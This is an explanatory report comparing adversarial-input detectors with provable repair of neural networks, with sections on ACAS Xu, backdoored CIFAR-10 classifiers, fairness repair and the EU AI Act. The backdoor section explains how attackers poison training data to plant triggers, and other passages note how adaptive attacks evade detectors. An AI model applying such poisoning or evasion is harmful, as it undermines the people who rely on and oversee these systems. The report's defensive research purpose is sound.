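Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected scores satisfy all the rules on every input for which that is possible. If the rules contradict one another on some input, the layer returns ⊥. They also prove that the top class changes only when the rules require it. Neither proof depends on the network's weights, so the guarantees still hold after retraining and apply even to networks too large for any verifier.

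#### Results and limits

The layer made all 45 ACAS Xu networks safe with respect to nine of the ten rules. It can't enforce the remaining rule, which limits the value of a score, because it handles only rules about the order of scores. The correction took about 0.25 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, but these networks are so small that this could make a prediction up to eight times slower.

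The corrected networks were 100% accurate, compared with about 94% for ART, an earlier method that trains networks to obey the rules. But the test labels came from the original networks, so 100% means that the advice never changed. No test input broke a rule in a way that required a new top advisory, so the test doesn't measure how good the advice is when the layer has to change it.

The layer also worked with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million parameters. The images came from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, such as flowers or fish. The rule required the five highest-scoring classes to all belong to the same group. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs. The layer corrected every violation without changing the top class, and took 0.82 milliseconds per input.

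### Provable repair in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods can change the weights of much larger networks, but the proofs for the largest ones cover less. For years, rules about whole regions were hard to enforce because a region can have so many corners. One with 16 dimensions has at least 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Ma, Wang and colleagues report that the best earlier method needed over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory to repair a network over one such region. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a patch network to limit side effects, but this works only for networks that use ReLU.

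Ma, Wang and colleagues' method, ProRepair, doesn't need the corners. It also changes the network's early layers, which extract features, instead of the last few, which turn features into labels. Changing the last layers can disturb the labels of many other inputs, and in one of their examples an earlier method lost nearly 40% of its accuracy this way. To repair a single input, ProRepair uses a verifier to find a small box of feature values that the last layers are guaranteed to label correctly. It then trains the early layers until the input's features fall inside the box.

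To repair a whole region, ProRepair

1. looks for an input that breaks the rule badly, and repairs it;
2. runs the verifier on the region;
3. halves any part where verification fails, choosing the input variable that seems to matter most, and starts again.

ProRepair stops without a repair if there are more than 10,000 parts, but any network it returns provably obeys the rule. It repaired all 36 ACAS Xu violations in the test, while the best earlier method repaired 8. It could also handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions as earlier methods could. If the comparison is with the 16-dimensional limit, that is about 288 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

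#### Repairing larger image classifiers

Ma, Wang and colleagues also repaired networks with backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the network gives any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, the label the attacker wants. Each repair had to make the network label 50 images with the trigger correctly. The table compares ProRepair with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method on ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 11 million parameters. Both methods corrected the labels of all 50 images in every repair.

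| Backdoor attack | Repair method | Clean accuracy, before and after | Other triggered images labelled correctly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 93.6% → 92.4% | 36.6% | 5,617 s |
| BadNets | ProRepair | 93.6% → 90.5% | 89.8% | 1.2 s |
| Blend | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 94.8% → 80.7% | 16.4% | 3,691 s |
| Blend | ProRepair | 94.8% → 90.4% | 68.0% | 1.3 s |
| TrojanNN | Sotoudeh and Thakur | 94.4% → 91.5% | 18.7% | 6,419 s |
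| TrojanNN | ProRepair | 94.4% → 92.1% | 62.4% | 1.3 s |

ProRepair is thousands of times faster here than the older method, and its repairs carry over much better to other images with the trigger. However, the older method lost less accuracy on BadNets. ProRepair's guarantee covers only the 50 chosen images, and the repaired network still mislabelled between 10% and 38% of the others, depending on the attack.

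#### Fairness and other properties

The rule in Ma, Xuan and colleagues' 2026 work is individual fairness, which requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender or age. A broader version requires the same decision even if their other attributes differ slightly. Suppose the small network from the verification example grants a loan if y is zero or more, and x₁ is the protected attribute. An applicant at (4, 0) gets the loan because y = 0.2, but a similar applicant at (8, 1) is refused because y = −0.6.

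ProF calculates the range of features that all similar versions of an applicant can produce, and trains the early layers to narrow it. It then solves for a change to the last layer that guarantees the same decision across that range. The proof covers the applicants chosen for the repair and everyone similar to them. For other people, fairness was measured but not proven. ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 95.9% across the full datasets, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier method.

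Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, calculate a network's output ranges as a function of its new weights, then solve for weights that satisfy the safety property. They edited image classifiers and a BERT language model that classifies text as positive or negative. The property was local robustness, which requires inputs close to a given one to get the same label.

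*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models, which are probably the largest networks in this line of work. It constrains the networks' gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Such a guarantee can, for example, limit how much a model relies on a particular word, but it doesn't rule out any particular answer, so it would not prevent a jailbreak.

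### Repairs that come without a proof

Many papers use "repair" for methods that provide no proof. These methods usually look for the neurons most responsible for some errors, adjust them, and measure whether the errors become rarer. Ma, Wang and colleagues put NNrepair, Arachne, CARE, I-REPAIR, VeRe and AI-Lancet in this group. Such methods can fail even on the inputs they were given to repair. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests, I-REPAIR corrected 78% of the 50 images it was given for the BadNets attack and none for Blend or TrojanNN.

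Two recent papers repair networks against adversarial inputs. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each neuron contributes to the errors, then use an evolutionary search to adjust those that contribute most. They aim to bring an attack's measured success rate below a target, and accuracy on clean inputs typically falls by less than 2%. They chose this approach partly because provable methods often struggle with larger networks. *DeepProv* (2025) reports a repair that raised a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack from 3.5% to about 74%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by less than one percentage point.

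Results like these are open to the same doubt as a detector's true-positive rate, because an adaptive attack may do better.

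## What does detection cover that repair does not, and the reverse?

An adversarial detector checks whether an attacker chose or altered an input. A provable repair enforces a rule relating the network's output to its input, regardless of where the input came from. Either one can work correctly on an input where the other doesn't help.

| | Adversarial detector | Provable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone alter this input? | Does the output obey the rule for this input? |
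| Needed beforehand | Clean inputs, and sometimes examples of attacks | A precise rule, with P and Q written as formulas |
| Guarantee | Usually none; certified detectors cover small changes | The rule holds on every input that the proof covers |
| At runtime | The system accepts or rejects the input | The system returns an output that obeys the rule |
| Typical error | Rejecting a clean input or accepting an attack | Enforcing a rule that is wrong or incomplete |

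Schotschneider and colleagues point out that running a monitor beside an unmodified network preserves the network's certification and avoids retraining. A repair that changes the weights produces a new network, and earlier test results may not apply to it. The new network may also be larger. Dong and colleagues' region-by-region corrections made their ACAS Xu networks 2 to 20 times bigger.

A repair's guarantee also covers only the network's output. Leino and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu can't determine the other aircraft's exact position, so it weights the network's scores for each possible position by that position's probability and picks the advisory with the highest total. As an example with invented scores, suppose that two positions are equally likely and a rule forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score at either one.

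| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Position B | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The network satisfies the rule at both positions, but the aircraft still stays on course. To prevent this, the designer would have to apply the rule to the averages as well.

### Where each one fails

Suppose an intruder is 1,600 feet straight ahead and approaching at a speed the rule covers. The sensors report this correctly, but the network still gives "clear of conflict" the highest score. A perfect adversarial detector accepts the reading because nobody altered it, so the dangerous advice goes through. A real detector might flag the reading because it is unusual, but that would count as a false positive. A network with a provable repair for this rule cannot give "clear of conflict" the highest score here.

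An altered photograph of a cat that a network labels "truck" is the opposite case. A detector might catch it, but a repair has no usable rule to enforce. The rule would have to be "if the picture shows a cat, the label must be 'cat'", and P would need a formula that picks out pictures of cats from 3,072 colour values. Such a formula would already be a perfect cat classifier. A repair can correct the network's labels for a list of known photographs, but an attacker can use one that isn't on the list.

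Even when a rule exists, an output can satisfy it and still be wrong. In their CIFAR-100 test, Leino and colleagues required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group as the top class. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a shark so that the network's first choice is "rose", with several kinds of fish close behind. Each group has exactly five classes, so the correcting layer fills the other four places with the other flowers. The output now obeys the rule, but "rose" is still the first choice. The correction has also removed the fish from the top five, and their presence was a useful clue that something was wrong. A detector that examines scores should therefore read them before the correction.

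The same thing can happen with sensor readings. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead applies at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If an attacker changes a reading of 1,600 feet to 2,000, the rule no longer forbids "clear of conflict". The proof covers the reading that reaches the network, not the other aircraft's true position. A detector that compares each reading with earlier ones, or with a second sensor, might flag the jump.

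### When the rule is robustness itself

Local robustness is the property that every input within a set distance of a given input gets the same label. It fits the usual form of a safety property:

P: x is within ε of the listed input x₁

Q: the label of x is y₁

An attack that changes the label within this distance breaks the rule, so a repair can stop the attack without detecting it.

Leino and colleagues tested this on a collision-detection benchmark that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017. A network predicts whether two vehicles following curved paths at different speeds will collide. The benchmark lists 500 inputs, each with its own radius and rule. The original network provably obeyed 328 of the rules. The ART training method raised this to 481 but lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 96.8%. The self-correcting layer enforced all 500 with no loss of accuracy and took about half a millisecond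 per input.

These 500 guarantees don't protect any other input. In a simplified version of the task with one number as input, the list might contain 0.30, labelled "collision", with a radius of 0.02. The repair then guarantees "collision" from 0.28 to 0.32. If the sensors send a reading of 0.40 and an attacker can flip the original network's answer by shifting it to 0.41, the same attack works on the repaired system, because no rule applies at either point. A designer would have to list future readings before they arrive to protect them this way. The unchanged accuracy doesn't show wider protection either, since none of the test inputs broke a rule.

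The rules also don't establish that the labels are right. Each one requires the label that the original network gave to the listed input, so if that label was wrong, the repaired network must give the same wrong label throughout the region.

The regions can be very small. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues repaired robustness within a distance of 0.0012. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is less than a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Ordinary digital images store only whole steps, so the region around one such image contains no others. The common perturbation limit of 8/255 is about 26 times larger. For handwritten digits, they used a distance of 0.03, or between seven and eight steps, which makes the guarantee more useful.

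A designer can't solve the problem by requiring local robustness everywhere, because only a network that gives every input the same label would meet that requirement. If inputs vary continuously and the network uses at least two labels, some inputs lie so close to a boundary between labels that a tiny change gives them a different label.

Allowing rejection removes this obstacle. Leino and colleagues cite earlier networks that abstain wherever they can't certify local robustness. For any input, listed or not, a change within the certified distance then can't turn an input accepted as a cat into one accepted as a dog. The network provably satisfies this safety property by raising alarms, so here detection and repair are the same thing. The drawback is that the network also rejects clean inputs near a boundary.

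A detector can also use a verifier's tools without producing a proof. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2023 monitor by Liu and colleagues that measures each input's robustness radius, the distance within which its label stays the same. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial inputs had much smaller radii than correctly classified ones, so a detector can flag inputs with small radii. As with mutation testing, an attacker could evade this check with a larger perturbation.

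### Are alarms acceptable in an unmanned aircraft?

Leino and colleagues accept that a monitor that flags broken rules gives some assurance. They chose to correct outputs instead because, they argue, a real-time system with no pilot on board, such as ACAS Xu, can't abort its computation in mid-flight.

This is a good argument against an alarm with no planned response. It is weaker if the designer has prepared a fallback, as Sinha and colleagues did for their simulated drone. But an aircraft seconds from a collision may have no safe fallback. Ignoring the network and staying on course has the same effect as following "clear of conflict", which may be the advice that the rule forbids.

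Correction needs a rule complete enough to lead to a good output, but many expert rules, like the one about an intruder straight ahead, only exclude bad advice. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that the network must learn the rest from data. Their layer keeps as much of the original order of scores as it can, so the same scores that produced the forbidden advice still influence which turn ranks first.

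A stricter rule allows fewer outputs but does more harm if it is wrong. One ACAS Xu rule allows only "clear of conflict" and weak left in the situations it covers. If strong right were the best advice in one of those situations, the layer would override the network whenever it correctly advised strong right. Leino and colleagues accept this and give the rule priority whenever it conflicts with the correct label.

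The correction layer returns ⊥ when its rules conflict, which also amounts to an alarm. Suppose one rule requires class A to score above class B for inputs up to 0.5, and another requires B to score above A for inputs from 0.5 upwards. No output satisfies both rules at exactly 0.5, so the layer returns ⊥. Its nine ACAS Xu rules never conflict in this way, but a longer set might, and the aircraft would then need a fallback. Correction is the better choice where the rules allow only good outputs, but designers still need to plan for an alarm.

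### Systems that use both

The simplest way to combine detection and repair is the alarm that Dong and colleagues suggest for unrepaired regions. It uses no suspicion score or threshold and goes off for every input in such a region, even when the network's output would have been correct.

#### Inferring rules from activations

The lack of written rules is a large obstacle to repair. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that infers part of each rule from the network itself. The designer states only the desired output, such as "the network correctly labels the image 5". The tool then

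1. runs the network on many inputs and records the activations in one layer;
2. trains a decision tree to predict from those activations whether the output will be as desired;
3. turns each path through the tree into a rule of the form "if these neurons are in these ranges, the output will be as desired";
4. asks a solver to prove the rule.

On a handwritten-digit classifier, one rule for the digit 5 had twelve conditions. Every held-out image that met them was a correctly labelled 5, and the rule covered 78% of the correctly labelled 5s in the held-out set. The solver proved in 15 seconds that any input covered by the rule gets the label 5, provided its pixels and activations stay within the ranges seen in the matching training images. But the rule uses a layer of ten neurons, apparently one score per digit, so it is nearly the same as saying that the network answers 5 when the score for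 5 is high. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes the solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

If a proof fails, the tool retries on a smaller region, and eventually on a single input, so a "proved" rule may cover just one image. The proof also concerns the label the network gives, not what the image shows, so an altered 3 whose activations match the pattern for 5 still satisfies the rule.

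At runtime, *Prophecy* tags each output as correct, incorrect or uncertain, whether or not anyone attacked the input. It could therefore catch an ordinary mistake on a clean input, which an adversarial detector should let through. Like a detector, though, it learns from examples and can be wrong.

The tags were unreliable on a larger model. Gopinath and colleagues used CLIP, which matches images with captions, to tell cars from trucks, and extracted rules that predict when its answer is right. The main rule for correct answers made no mistakes on the training images, but only 67.0% of the answers it approved on test images were correct. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so approving every answer would have done just as well. The main rule for wrong answers caught only four of the 49.

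Other tools use *Prophecy*'s rules for detection and repair. AntidoteRT checks for activation patterns typical of images with a backdoor trigger, then uses those patterns to estimate the correct label. NNrepair uses the inferred rules to define correct behaviour when it adjusts a network's weights.

#### Repairing only what a detector flags

*DeepProv*, also from September 2025, changes a network's activations at runtime without changing its weights. It records which neurons are active on clean and on adversarial inputs, then sets neurons that are active only on adversarial inputs to zero. For other suspicious neurons, it replaces the activation with a value typical of clean inputs. It keeps a change only if the change improves accuracy under attack by more than it lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

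The method was less effective on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier because the network has so many neurons with such varied activations that typical values are hard to choose. The designers therefore added an adversarial-input detector to determine when to apply the repair. Accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks rose from 3.1% to 63.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.9% to 84.7%.

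A false alarm does less harm in this design than in a system that rejects inputs, because the clean image still gets a label, which may well be right. The design does not reduce the harm from a missed attack, which goes to the unrepaired network. That network labelled only 3.1% of the attacked images correctly.

The repair's success depended heavily on which attack it was designed for in advance. A repair designed for the one-step method also worked against projected gradient descent, with 65.9% accuracy, but one designed for the black-box attack Square left accuracy under projected gradient descent at 10.9%. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.3, far more than the usual 8/255. The main tests used standard attacks that were not designed to evade the detector or the repair. *DeepProv* combines detection with repair only in the loose sense of "repair", because it offers no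 proof.

### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets separate requirements for handling ordinary errors and handling attacks in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Their technical solutions for this must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples.

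A detector would mainly help meet the duty concerning attacks, while a repair that enforces a rule on ordinary sensor readings would mainly help meet the duty concerning errors. A robustness repair could also count towards preventing attacks. The article doesn't require either technique in every case, nor does it require testing with adaptive attacks. It sets no perturbation budget, minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate, and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

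The duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, for which the date had been 2 August 2026;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

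The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the AI Act. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. The Commission's original proposal changed when Articles 9 to 15 apply but not their content, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

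The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on adversarial machine learning in 2025 that sets out common terms for attacks and defences. The report is a voluntary reference, so it creates no legal duty to detect attacks.
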